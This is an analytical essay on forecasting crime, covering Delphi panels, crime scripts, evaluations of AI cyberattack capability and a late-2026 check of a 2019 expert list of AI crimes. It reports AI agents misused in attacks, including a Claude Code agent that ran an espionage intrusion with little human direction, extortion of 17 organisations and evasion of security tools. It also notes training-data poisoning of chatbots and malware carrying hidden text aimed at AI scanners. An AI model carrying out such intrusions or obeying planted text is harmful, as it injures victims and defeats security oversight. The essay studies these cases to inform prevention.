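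*Criminology and the crystal ball* (Grundy, Rogerson and Pease, winter 1998/99) describes a research project that included another British Delphi, with a panel of "domain experts". The article does not list the panel's answers. It names three coming crime harvests but does not state whether the panel suggested them. The first was the introduction of the euro, "unless very carefully managed", a condition that meant the forecast could not be proved wrong. Police found fewer counterfeit euro notes in 2002 than counterfeits of the old currencies the year before. The second was the Year 2000 computer bug. Fraudulent "fixes" for it already existed when the article appeared, but it led to little crime afterwards. The third was digital television, whose distinctive aerials were supposed to show burglars which homes to rob. An aerial singles out a home only while few others have one, and digital television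 soon reached almost everyone.

Grundy and colleagues argue that a prediction ideally turns out wrong, because people heed it and prevent the harm. Tafoya likewise told the chiefs that early action might avert the riots, and in the FBI Law Enforcement Bulletin (1990) he urged police to see themselves as social engineers more than crime fighters. Prevention is a fair reason to make such forecasts, but it also gives forecasters an excuse for every failure. The excuse is credible only if someone can show which measure the forecast prompted and how that measure stopped the crime. Companies and governments did spend heavily on the Year 2000 bug, though mainly to keep computers running. Nobody has pointed to a comparable campaign against thefts of digital televisions.

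The Belgian Federal Police tried the method in a pilot project, in which its strategic analysis section asked experts on criminal and social trends how crime might develop. The published account examines the conditions under which police can use a Delphi and concludes that, where these hold, it can complement ordinary crime analysis. Loo (2002), in *The Delphi method*, had already recommended the technique to police managers and described its pitfalls. The Belgian account does not include the panel's forecasts, so outsiders cannot tell from it how accurate they were. A force that fears publishing its forecasts would help criminals could leave a sealed copy with an outside body, to be opened once the forecast period ends.

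### What experiments say about accuracy

*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviews studies that tested Delphi on questions with known answers. Delphi groups beat the simple average of estimates from people who never interacted in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. They beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. These counts don't show how large the differences were. The review found no consistent advantage over other structured ways of combining opinions. An editorial, *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, adds that few studies have checked the method's accuracy and that many of these omit the relevant conditions, which makes it hard to say when Delphi works best.

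Graefe and Armstrong (2011), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, ran a larger direct comparison with 227 people, forming 11 groups for each of four methods. The methods were Delphi, open meetings, nominal groups, whose members write down estimates before discussing them, and prediction markets, where people bet on the answer. Each group estimated ten factual percentages. The four methods showed no statistically significant difference in overall accuracy. Delphi was more accurate than a simple average of individual estimates, while nominal groups and markets were little better than that average. Participants preferred personal contact to communicating by computer, so the method people like best may not be the one that helps them most.

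These results suggest that pooling estimates through a Delphi usually works somewhat better than averaging them, and probably no worse than holding a meeting. A Delphi might help more with crime than it did in Graefe and Armstrong's experiment, which used a task where group members did not hold different pieces of the answer. A police officer, a banker and a programmer know different things about fraud, and feedback lets them share that knowledge.

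Other differences suggest that panels would do worse at forecasting crime than they did in the experiments. When a question already has a factual answer, people's errors often fall on both sides of it, so combining their estimates cancels some of the errors out. Errors about future crime tend to fall on the same side, as they did in 1986, and averaging cannot remove an error that everyone shares. The experimenters also chose the questions, whereas a crime panel has to think of a crime before it can estimate anything about it. Experiments on known percentages don't measure how well a panel does that. The Home Office panel made 101 suggestions, but there is no count of the crimes it failed to suggest.

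### Two panels on AI

Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, has applied the Delphi method to AI-enabled crime. In a June 2024 horizon scan, it identified five types of such crime involving cryptocurrency. Elliptic (2025) then broke these into 16 trends and consulted 40 participants from police forces, regulators, crypto businesses and universities over three rounds. Participants rated each trend from 1 to 7 on how common it already was, how likely it was to become mainstream within three years, and how much impact it would have. They expected AI crime trends, including deepfake scams and AI-enabled illicit goods and services, to become more mainstream in that time and to have a notable impact. An earlier academic Delphi, *Preventing the money laundering and terrorist financing risks*, consulted 52 experts and highlighted privacy-enhanced cryptocurrencies and digital-only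 financial services.

Asking about current prevalence improves on most earlier panels because it separates a crime's present level from its expected growth. But a likelihood rating of 5 out of 7 is not a probability, and Elliptic's summary gives no threshold for "mainstream", so no number of deepfake scams in 2028 would prove the panel wrong. Elliptic could repeat the prevalence question then and compare the answers, but this would measure opinions about crime rather than crime itself. Elliptic also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells its analysis to the kinds of firms and agencies that the report advises.

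The largest AI panel has produced numbers closer to a forecast. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts judged 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. For each risk within their expertise, they divided their probability among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or comparable damage to society.

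Most of the criminal misuse falls under "weapons and cyberattacks", which also covers weapons that states build. On average, the experts gave this category a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if organisations and governments added no new AI safeguards, and 12% if they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. About 27% of the panel put it among their three greatest concerns, more than chose any other risk. The experts judged the finance sector highly vulnerable to fraud and scams, a separate category, but did not place them among the five most severe risks.

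Unlike most of the Delphi forecasts above, these estimates have a probability and a date, but they would still be hard to score in 2030. The 21% applies only if nobody adds safeguards, and the actual world may match neither scenario. Some categories overlap, so an AI-assisted biological attack could count under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". The financial threshold also needs a rule for adding up small crimes. If victims of AI scams lose as much as victims of other scams, AI's 12% share of Gallup's $68 billion would be about $8 billion a year in one country. Worldwide, over five years, losses from such scams might pass $100 billion without any event that most people would call a catastrophe.

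In 2030, checking the panel's 24 estimates together would reveal more about its accuracy than checking any one of them. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and gave all 24 more than 5% even with new safeguards. Adding up these minimum figures, the panel expected at least two of the 24 categories to produce a catastrophe by late 2030 if nobody added safeguards. If the risks were independent, the chance of seeing no catastrophe would be at most 11%. If they all depended on the same underlying causes, it could be as high as 78%. Saeri and colleagues think catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated, but they did not ask for a joint estimate, so it is unclear how strongly five years without a catastrophe would count against the panel.

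The study describes the percentages as a summary of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies. It also reports that the results agree with estimates on forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", which would allow a true figure of 2% where the panel said 20%. That is a very wide margin for a government deciding how much to spend on protection. The study's data are public, so anyone can check the ratings after 2030.

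## What can crime scripts tell us in advance?

A Delphi panel can only rate the crimes its members think of. A crime script gives an analyst a more methodical way to think of them, by breaking a crime into steps and asking how each step could change. Derek Cornish, a criminologist at the London School of Economics, introduced the technique in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention* (1994). He wanted to help prevent familiar crimes, and most scripts still describe crimes that have already happened.

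### A crime as a play

Cornish borrowed the idea of a script from research on how people and computers understand stories. Roger Schank and Robert Abelson had proposed that people have a mental "restaurant script" that lets them enter, wait for a table, order, eat and pay without working out each time what comes next. Cornish argued that experienced offenders follow similar routines. A crime script divides the routine into scenes, each with roles (including the victim's), props such as tools and vehicles, and a location.

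The act that the law punishes is usually one of several scenes in a crime script. The table gives a shortened version of Cornish's script for joyriding, with responses from *Step 35* of the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's guide for crime analysts.

| Scene | What the joyrider does | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Gets tools and picks a partner | Controls on the sale of duplicate keys |
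| Entry | Goes into a car park | Barriers and attendants |
| Waiting | Loiters without attracting notice | Cameras or regular patrols |
| Choice of target | Rejects cars with alarms | Visible protection on tempting cars |
| Theft | Gets in and starts the car | An immobiliser |
| Exit | Drives out | An attendant at the exit |
| Aftermath | Drives for fun, then abandons the car | A tracking device, or a watch on dumping sites |

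A police force that thought only about the theft itself would see one or two of these seven opportunities. Because the scenes come in a fixed order, analysts can also see what they don't know, for example when offenders have described a theft in detail but nobody has asked how they prepared for it.

Cornish wanted scripts to be specific. A joyrider needs an exciting car for one night, while a professional thief who resells cars needs somewhere to hide and disguise them. A single script for "car theft" would obscure this difference, and a measure that stops one offender may not stop the other.

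### Writing the script before the crime

Cornish's idea of varying the scenes in a crime script can also be applied to crimes that nobody has yet seen. He divided professional car theft into five scenes: stealing, hiding, disguising, marketing and handing over the car. With two ways of playing each scene, there are 32 routes through the crime, and with three ways there are 243. Cornish compared this to a slot machine, because few of the combinations succeed. The method produces candidates quickly but doesn't help choose among them.

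The other idea is to look for existing scripts that offenders could join together. In the 1980s some "phone phreaks", who had learned to use the telephone network secretly and for free, moved on to hacking computers in other countries. In 1993 joyriders in Britain used a radio scanner to find police cars and ram them. Cornish thought they had probably bought the scanner to avoid the police during other crimes.

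To narrow down the candidates, a forecaster can take a new product and go through an existing crime script scene by scene, asking which steps the product makes cheaper, faster or more likely to succeed, and which stay hard. Ekblom gives the example of a borough that introduces wheelie bins, which burglars then use to climb garden walls and store loot. Before the bins were delivered, a forecaster could have gone through a burglary script and asked how a large wheeled container outside every house might help burglars in each scene.

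The step of a crime that stays hard even with AI limits how far the crime can grow. That step is difficult to judge without real cases because, as Cornish warned, hypothetical accounts lack the "richness of detail, improvisation and mistakes" found in real ones.

### Scripting fraud by cloned voice

A crime script for voice-cloning fraud, for example, can draw on older frauds. Leclerc and Morgenthaler (2023), in *Examining emerging fraud facilitated by the internet through crime scripts*, reviewed scripts for different kinds of internet fraud and found that all of them involved communicating with the victim, recruiting people who make the fraud possible, and using money mules, who pass stolen money through their own accounts.

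| Scene | What the offender needs | What cloning changes | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | A victim, and a person the victim trusts | Little | Families and firms share less about themselves in public |
| Imitation | A convincing voice | A great deal | Cloning services check that the speaker has agreed |
| The call | A reason to pay at once | The story is easier to believe | The victim hangs up and rings the real person on a known number |
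| Payment | A way for the victim to send money | Nothing | A bank delays the payment, or a second employee must approve it |
| Getting away with the money | Accounts, and people to run them | Nothing | Banks freeze the receiving accounts |

The script includes what the victim and the bank do as well as what the offender does. Dehghanniri's doctoral thesis at University College London, *Goal-driven Elaboration of Crime Scripts*, shows why this helps. An earlier script for a false-invoice fraud listed only the dishonest employee's actions. Dehghanniri added a step in which the firm confirms each new invoice with the employee's manager, which gave the firm a new way to catch the fraud.

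Voice cloning could reduce the work behind each successful fraud and make handling the money a larger share of it. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt takes an offender one hour, one attempt in 100 succeeds, and collecting and moving the money takes ten hours after each success. Each successful fraud then takes 110 hours, about 9% of them spent handling the money. If a cloned voice raises the success rate to one in ten, each successful fraud takes 20 hours, half of them spent handling the money. Even if every attempt worked, each fraud would still take 11 hours, because the offender would still have to collect and move the money.

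The same numbers suggest that offenders will start calling people with little money, who were not worth the effort before. An offender who was content to earn $2,000 for 110 hours of work would earn the same hourly rate from about $360 for 20 hours.

Two checkable predictions follow. Their probabilities are rough judgements because the script does not include any. Some risk modellers try to estimate a probability for each step from evidence.

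- **Losses per victim will fall.** The FBI's report for 2028 will show a lower average loss per AI-related distress scam than its report for 2026 (65%). The forecast is void if either report omits the number of complaints or the total losses for these scams.
- **Offenders will still need people to handle the money.** Of the first ten federal prosecutions for voice-clone fraud that the US Department of Justice announces after 1 January 2027, at least seven will include a defendant accused of collecting or moving victims' money (75%). The forecast is void if there are fewer than ten by the end of 2029.

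Either prediction could mislead. People are less likely to report small losses, so the average loss in the FBI's figures might stay high while the true average falls. Money mules are easier to catch than the callers because they leave their names on bank accounts, so a count of seven would be only weak evidence that moving money is the hard part. A count of two would be more interesting because it might mean that offenders had found a way to collect money without helpers.

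### Few scripts have faced a test

Criminologists have written many crime scripts but have rarely checked them. *Crime scripting* (Dehghanniri and Borrion, 2021) reviews more than 100 scripts published between 1994 and 2018 and confirms that the technique was becoming more popular. Dehghanniri's thesis covers 100 original scripts from 61 publications up to 2016. Cyber-fraud was the largest category, with 20 scripts.

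Dehghanniri discusses only five publications that examined the quality of their script or of the data behind it. One team tested its script by using it to prompt a brainstorming session about prevention, but had no comparison group without a script. Dehghanniri found no attempt in two decades to measure whether scripting helps people prevent crime.

The review did not count how many scripts concerned future crimes. Most of the sources it lists, such as court files, police reports and interviews with victims, record past crimes. Eleven of the 61 publications did not describe their data. The review covered only published work in English, so it may have missed better or more forward-looking scripts that police forces keep secret.

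Scripts also depend on who writes them. Dehghanniri gave 21 Dutch students who were new to scripting the same short training and showed them the same silent 33-second video of a shop robbery on a loop for 15 minutes. Their scripts shared some information about the main stages but differed widely in how complete they were. In a second experiment, people who knew what their script was for tended to include details that served that purpose and leave out others. If people disagree about the steps of a robbery they are watching, they will probably disagree more about a crime they have to imagine. A bank's analyst and a phone company's analyst could easily write different scripts for the same future fraud.

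An analyst could test a forward-looking script with fairly little effort by publishing it with a date, waiting for the first ten real cases, and noting which steps matched and which were missing.

### The expensive steps of a cyberattack

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, apply similar reasoning to hacking in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They argue that the main danger is AI sharply reducing the time, money or rare skill that some steps of an attack require. For example, finding a software flaw that nobody else knows about can take an expert months, which has kept most criminals from carrying out some attacks.

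Their method has four stages. They first choose a set of typical attacks. Drawing on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, they settled on seven types, including phishing, malware and attacks that flood a service with traffic. Next, they use records of past breaches and experts' estimates to find bottlenecks, the steps that take the most resources from attackers. They then design tests of whether an AI model can do those steps. Finally, they run the tests and estimate how much the model would reduce the resources an attacker needs.

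They tried the method on the AI model Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 hacking challenges. It passed 40% of the tests of staying hidden but only about 6% of the tests of exploiting software flaws. They concluded that AI mainly gave attackers speed and scale. In a summary for general readers, *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) added that existing tests often overlook staying hidden and keeping long-term access to a system, where AI could be particularly effective.

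The part about flaws was soon out of date. By June 2026, the AI company Anthropic was describing one of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, as finding and exploiting flaws at a level approaching that of the most skilled human researchers. The steps of a cyberattack had changed little in that time, but one of the hardest had become much easier for AI. A forecast based on which steps stay hard therefore needs frequent updating, even when the script is still accurate.

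### What 832 banned accounts used AI for

Anthropic's records show which steps attackers use an AI model for. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers summarised what each account did with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and matched the actions to ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods kept by the American non-profit MITRE. This produced 13,873 observations. The catalogue has 14 "tactics", which are goals such as getting into a network, and hundreds of techniques for reaching them.

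| Step | Share of accounts that used Claude for it |
|---|---|
| Developing malware and other tools | 69% |
| Disguising malicious files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 56% |
| Disabling or weakening security software | 55% |
| Moving from one computer to others inside a network | 6.5% |

Attackers used AI mostly to prepare, and much less once they were inside a network and had to react to what they found. Moving between computers accounted for only 0.7% of observations. DeepMind's point about evasion looks right, since 84% of the accounts used Claude for some form of it, but this is a weak test because evasion was already common and the catalogue lists 64 ways of doing it.

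The pattern shifted slightly between the first and second half of the year. Tool development appeared 12% less often and phishing 8.6% less, while searching a network for user accounts appeared 8.9% more often and automated removal of data 6.2% more. Guru and colleagues read this as a move towards live operations, because attackers usually do the last two only after breaking in. Overall, activity remained concentrated on early steps.

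Their risk scores rose much more sharply. The share of accounts they rated medium risk or higher went from about 33% to 56%. Each score, from 0 to 100, adds up points for the attacker's intent and skill, the help the model could give, and the actual or possible harm. The company designed the score itself and admits that better detection may explain part of the rise. Guru and colleagues also point out that a score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether the attack will succeed.

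These figures come from one company's detections, which limits what a forecaster can do with them:

- They omit attackers whom Anthropic did not catch, and those who used other companies' models or ran a model on their own computers.
- They cover only the banned accounts with enough detail to match to the catalogue, so they cannot show how common AI-enabled hacking is.
- They leave out whatever an attacker did without Claude. An attacker who asked for help with malware may have moved through the network by hand.
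- They record use, which is different from uplift. Attackers may ask for help with malware because it is convenient, even if they could have written it themselves.

The accounts also concern hacking, so they contain little information about frauds such as voice cloning. Other collections of incidents fill some of these gaps but are also incomplete.

### The step between the steps

The account with the highest score, 100, belonged to an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to ordinary security-testing tools. The agent scanned targets, broke into systems, collected passwords and other credentials, and used them to move further in, deciding for itself what to try next. People chose the strategy and directed the removal of data, but left the operational work to the agent. The campaign compromised government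 and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

The campaign stood out because the agent carried the attack from one step to the next, and ATT&CK had no entry for that. The campaign's list of steps was unremarkable. It used 30 techniques, more than the median of 16, but several accounts rated low risk used more than 30. Across all 832 accounts, the number of techniques had a correlation of only 0.27 with the risk score, so it explains about 7% of the variation in the score.

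All 13,873 observations fitted the catalogue, but this doesn't rule out new methods. The analysts had extracted actions in order to match them to its entries, so they would have recorded a new combination of old techniques as a set of familiar ones.

A forecaster who wrote a script for network intrusion in early 2025 would probably have listed the right steps and could have guessed which ones AI would help with. But the script could easily have missed the campaign's main novelty, because it would have left out the work between steps. Suppose an attack has seven steps, and an expert needs two hours after each of the first six to read the results and choose what to do next. The script would omit those 12 hours of skilled work. An AI agent that took over this work would make the attack much cheaper without making any single step easier.

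DeepMind's tests came closer to catching this, since some required a model to combine several skills in a simulated network. But each challenge allowed only 30 commands, too few to show much about whether a model can keep a long operation going. Crime scripts can also account for this problem, because they already include roles and Cornish described how offenders join scripts together. A forecaster could add a column for who decides what happens next, and ask whether each new technology could take over that role.

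Anthropic has begun talks with MITRE about adding categories for the behaviour of AI agents to MITRE's catalogue. If MITRE adds them, the number of recorded attacks run by agents will rise from zero in the first year, partly because of the new categories. Anyone forecasting the growth of these attacks should decide in advance which version of the catalogue will be used to judge the forecast.

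## Which AI crimes did experts expect in 2018 to 2020, and which came?

A crime script examines one crime at a time, so planners first have to choose which future crimes to script. Between 2018 and 2020, shortly before chatbots and image generators reached the public, three groups of experts described the AI crimes they expected. The group that met at University College London (UCL) in February 2019 produced a ranked list, which makes its forecasts the easiest to check.

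### Sorting crimes on a grid

UCL's Dawes Centre for Future Crime invited 31 people to a two-day workshop: 14 academics, ten people from the police, defence and other public bodies, and seven from companies. The organisers had collected examples of possible AI crimes from research papers, news reports and fiction, and delegates could add their own. The delegates looked up to 15 years ahead. They could include acts that weren't yet illegal, because the organisers assumed that the law could adapt.

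Six mixed groups rated the crimes on four dimensions:

- harm to victims or to society
- profit, meaning how far the crime achieves the offender's aim, which could be money, terror or the ruin of someone's reputation
- achievability, meaning how feasible the crime is with the technology and data an offender could get
- difficulty of defeat, meaning how hard it is to prevent the crime, detect it or make it unprofitable

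For each dimension, each group had a grid of 16 squares in seven columns of 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 squares. Delegates wrote each crime on a sticky note and moved the notes around until they ran from least worrying on the left to most worrying on the right, with room for only one crime at each end.

The grid is quick to use and stops people from rating everything as serious, but it shows only how the crimes compare with one another. Delegates who thought every crime improbable would still have had to rate one as the most achievable.

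The organisers numbered the columns from −3 to +3 and averaged each crime's position across the groups. They rescaled the averages so that each dimension had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and then combined the four numbers:

score = the smaller of (achievability + difficulty of defeat) and (harm + profit)

The sum of achievability and difficulty of defeat represents the chance that a crime succeeds, and the sum of harm and profit represents its impact. A crime needs both a high chance of success and a high impact to score high.

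Suppose the six groups put fraud by faked voice in columns 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0 for harm, which averages 1. If the harm positions of all the crimes average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.25, the rescaled figure is 0.8. These numbers and the others in the table are invented.

| Crime | Harm | Profit | Achievability | Difficulty of defeat | Harm + profit | Achievability + difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
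| Fraud by faked voice | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Attack with a driverless car | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Stalking with AI | −1.2 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | −1.7 | 1.6 | −1.7 |

If stalking with AI became very easy and almost impossible to stop, achievability and difficulty of defeat would both rise to 2. Their sum would go from 1.6 to 4, but the score would stay at −1.7 because harm plus profit would still be the smaller sum. A crime that people consider minor therefore ranks low, however common it is likely to become. The formula also counts profit only towards impact, although profit is a main reason offenders choose one crime over another.

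The ranking therefore measures concern and gives no probability for any crime or date by which it should appear. The length of the list is also uncertain, because the researchers counted 18 categories in their summary but described 20 crimes in the text. Greatrix also gives 20 in *AI enabled future crime*, a blog post from UCL's policy unit.

### The twenty crimes in late 2026

The table gives each crime on the workshop's list one of three labels. "Common" means a public body, company or research team has counted at least 100 cases or attempts, or treats the crime as a regular practice. "Documented but rare" means at least one real case is on record, but nobody has shown that the crime happens regularly. "No criminal case found" means the public record seems to contain only demonstrations, use by states, or versions without AI. A case counts only if AI played the role the workshop described.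 Like the workshop, the table includes conduct that is not illegal everywhere.

Some entries rest on two broad sources. *A Review of Crime at Machine Speed* (Bailo, Sirignano and colleagues, 2026) covers research and police reporting up to October 2025, and HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* summarises the FBI's first count of AI-related complaints. Other entries rest on court cases and on the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers. Others come from companies that dealt with the crimes directly, including Anthropic, Google, Sony Music and the security firms Group-IB and Check Point. Two entries come from NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites.

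| Crime | Concern in 2019 | State in late 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faked audio or video of a person | High (top of the list) | Common | Scammers use voice clones and fake videos of loved ones, as HSToday reports |
| Driverless vehicles as weapons | High | No criminal case found | Attackers still drive the vehicles themselves |
| Phishing tailored by AI | High | Common | Europol listed it in 2025 among the ways AI speeds up organised crime, as Bailo and colleagues note |
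| Disrupting systems run by AI | High | Documented but rare | In 2022 hackers used Yandex's automated dispatch system to send dozens of taxis to one Moscow street |
| Large-scale blackmail | High | Documented but rare | One offender used Anthropic's Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them, Anthropic reported in 2025 |
| Fake news written by AI | High | Common | NewsGuard had found more than 1,200 unreliable AI-written news sites by 2025 |
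| Criminal use of military robots | Medium | No criminal case found | Known users are armed forces |
| Fake AI products ("snake oil") | Medium | Common | The FTC began a campaign against deceptive AI claims in 2024 |
| Poisoning of training data | Medium | Documented but rare | NewsGuard found chatbots repeating claims from a pro-Russian network that seems to aim at them |
| Cyberattacks that adapt to many targets | Medium | Documented but rare | An AI agent did most of the work in an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 |
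| Autonomous attack drones | Medium | No criminal case found | Mexican cartels drop explosives from drones that people steer |
| Shutting people out of online services | Medium | No criminal case found | Offenders get accounts suspended with floods of false complaints, without known use of AI |
| Tricking face recognition | Medium | Common | Group-IB detected more than 1,100 deepfake attempts against one Indonesian lender |
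| Crashing markets through trades | Medium | No criminal case found | A fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly moved US share prices in 2023, but involved no trading scheme |
| Exploiting bias in algorithms | Low | Common | Google made a rule in 2024 against pages mass-produced to game its search rankings |
| Burglar robots | Low | No criminal case found | Burglars still enter homes themselves |
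| Evading detection by AI | Low | Documented but rare | In 2025 Check Point found malware with hidden text meant to make AI tools call it harmless, which failed |
| Fake reviews written by AI | Low | Common | An FTC rule of 2024 bans fake reviews, including AI-written ones |
| Stalking with AI | Low | Documented but rare | A Massachusetts man pleaded guilty in 2025 to stalking a professor, partly through chatbots that posed as her |
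| Forgery of art and music | Low (bottom of the list) | Common, in music only | Sony Music had removed more than 75,000 AI fakes of its artists by 2025 |

Eight of the 20 crimes are common, six are documented but rare, and six have no known case. The workshop's 15-year forecast runs until early 2034, so it is too early to call those last six false alarms.

"Common" doesn't mean that AI dominates a type of crime. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* reports that the FBI's complaint centre received more than a million complaints in 2025, so those that mentioned AI were about 2% of the total. Some labels are debatable. Yandex's dispatch software is AI only in a loose sense, and many of the fakes that Sony removed may have fooled nobody. The entry on adaptive cyberattacks relies on Anthropic's records up to March 2026 and may be out of date, because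 models have become much better at hacking since then.

### Concern was a poor guide to what came

| Concern in 2019 | Common | Documented but rare | No criminal case found |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (6 crimes) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Medium (8 crimes) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Low (6 crimes) | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The crimes that worried delegates least have appeared exactly as often as those that worried them most. The ranking measures concern, so this doesn't make it wrong, but its order would not have helped police predict which crimes would come first.

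Of the four ratings, achievability predicted which crimes would become common much better than the total did. The researchers described five crimes as highly achievable or at least above average: faked audio and video, driverless vehicles as weapons, tailored phishing, fake news and snake oil. Four of these are now common. They described seven others as hard to achieve, or reported that delegates doubted they were feasible: disrupting AI systems, large-scale blackmail, data poisoning, adaptive cyberattacks, crashing markets, evading detection and forgery. Of these, only forgery is now common, and five of the other six are documented but rare. The researchers did not clearly say how achievable the remaining eight crimes were.

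This result could be partly luck, since it covers only 12 crimes, and whoever labels a crime in 2026 already knows how it turned out. Still, the delegates seem to have judged feasibility fairly well, and the formula combined that judgement with three others. A future workshop could publish the achievability rating separately, with a date, as its forecast.

Delegates misjudged the feasibility of forgery because they had physical paintings in mind, although the category also included music. AI can't easily fake an old canvas well enough to pass inspection by a gallery or auction house, but someone can upload a forged song to a streaming service in minutes.

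Judgements about text generation went out of date quickly. Eighteen months after the workshop, Clark (2020) noted in *Import AI 210* that delegates had rated some crimes that need good text generation as fairly hard to achieve, and wondered how much this had already changed with newer language models.

### Robots did not come

Four of the six crimes without a known case need a machine that moves around by itself: a driverless vehicle, a military robot, an attack drone or a burglar robot. The other 16 crimes need only software, and 14 of them have appeared. Project 2020 also wrongly expected crimes that depended on augmented reality lenses.

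The researchers recognized that AI was better suited to online crime than to physical crime, but noted that this offers little protection because so much of life is online. Attacks using driverless vehicles were still among the six crimes of highest concern. Delegates reasoned that an attacker would no longer have to recruit drivers and could direct several vehicles at once.

Nobody has yet used a driverless vehicle as a weapon, even though driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities. An attacker would have to defeat the car's safety systems, which takes rare skill, while anybody with a licence can rent a truck. On 1 January 2025 a man drove a pickup truck into a crowd in New Orleans and killed 14 people. The same day another man blew up a Tesla outside a hotel in Las Vegas while he was in the driver's seat. He had used AI as a source of information, asking ChatGPT about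 explosives.

A crime script would have shown in 2019 that automating the driving in a vehicle attack helps most attackers very little, because driving is an easy step. Automation would matter more to a group that wanted to strike many places without losing members, and such a group could still appear before 2034.

### The crimes missing from the list

None of the 20 descriptions covers fake sexual images of real people or AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The researchers came close, since they listed sexual gratification among the motives for crime and their entry on blackmail allowed for fake evidence. But delegates could rank only the crimes written on sticky notes, so they did not rank these two.

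Sexual images were already the main use of deepfakes. Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol's *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence* cites a count of 15,000 deepfake videos online in September 2019, seven months after the workshop. About 96% were pornographic, and almost all of those used the faces of famous women. Private people became targets in large numbers later, when the tools needed only a photo or two.

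Bailo and colleagues describe a surge in crimes involving sexually explicit deepfakes in South Korea, which has raised penalties and made it a crime to possess or view them. Australia has criminalised sharing them without consent, and Britain has announced offences for creating them.

In *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime*, Lawal and Jones describe research on AI-made child abuse images presented at a British workshop in March 2025. Researchers had collected 3,512 of these images from one dark-web forum and judged 90% of them realistic enough to fall under the same law as real abuse images. Offenders had trained some models on pictures of real victims. Other offenders turned innocent photos of children into explicit ones and used them for blackmail.

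Measured by money, the workshop's largest omission was investment fraud. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports $632 million in AI-assisted investment losses for 2025, 71% of all the AI losses the FBI recorded. These frauds often use a deepfake of somebody famous, and delegates did foresee impersonation. Their examples were a child asking elderly parents for money, a caller seeking access to a secure system, and a politician behaving badly.

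Sexual images are probably the most common AI-enabled crime. The FBI's complaint centre, IC3, sends crimes against children to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American non-profit, so they don't appear in its fraud figures. The Center received about 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and about 67,000 in 2024, three times the number of AI complaints that the FBI counted in 2025. The comparison is rough, because online companies file most of the Center's reports and one offender can account for many of them. The Center's reports also leave out adult victims.

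Many of these cases involve no payment, and each usually has one victim. They still belong on a list of AI crimes because they are probably the kind that has harmed the most people in the most personal way.

### Were the experts thinking too big, or reading the news?

The UCL researchers gave two partial explanations for their delegates' choices. Delegates seemed to worry most about crimes that could be committed on a large scale, and to rate severe harm to one person below lesser or vaguer harm to many. The researchers also accepted that current events, including anxieties about elections and disinformation, had shaped the discussion.

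The preference for scale clearly affected the ranking. Delegates rated the harm from stalking as low because it targets one person at a time, and Greatrix repeats that it could not operate at scale. The delegates also considered fake reviews, burglar robots and attacks on face recognition small or local. Two of these four crimes, fake reviews and attacks on face recognition, are now common, compared with six of the other 16.

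Delegates mistakenly treated crimes that target one person at a time as crimes that affect few people. AI makes each attempt easier, so one offender can repeat a small crime thousands of times, and thousands of offenders can each commit it once. Delegates understood this about phishing but didn't apply it to crimes motivated by control, revenge or sex.

Recent news also influenced the forecasts. The researchers illustrated the driverless vehicle threat with five attacks from 2016 and 2017 in which people drove vehicles into crowds in Western cities. Drones had disrupted Gatwick airport two months before the workshop. During the workshop, newspapers reported that OpenAI had built a text generator it considered too dangerous to release, which strengthened the delegates' belief that AI could write fake news. The entry on stalking refers to a story from the same period about a Saudi app that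 let men track women.

Of these four news-driven crimes, only fake news is now common, compared with seven of the other 16. Four cases are too few to prove much, but drawing on recent headlines doesn't seem to have improved the forecasts.

Neither a preference for scale nor the influence of headlines explains why sexual crimes were missing from the list. A preference for scale would have ranked them low but not excluded them, since stalking was on the list. If the list had followed the news, sexual deepfakes would have been near the top. Deepfakes became widely known, and got their name, at the end of 2017, when a Reddit user posted fake pornographic videos of actresses.

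The workshop's design is a more likely cause. Each session began with a briefing on a technology, such as fake content or robots, and then asked what crimes it might allow. This leads people to think about impressive uses of the technology rather than who usually gets hurt. The researchers named the Home Office, the National Crime Agency, a face-verification company and a retail trade body among the participating organisations, but no charity for victims or child protection. The National Crime Agency does investigate child abuse, so a participant may have known about the risk. Without a list of delegates and their specialisms, this explanation remains a guess.

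### What the 2018 authors expected

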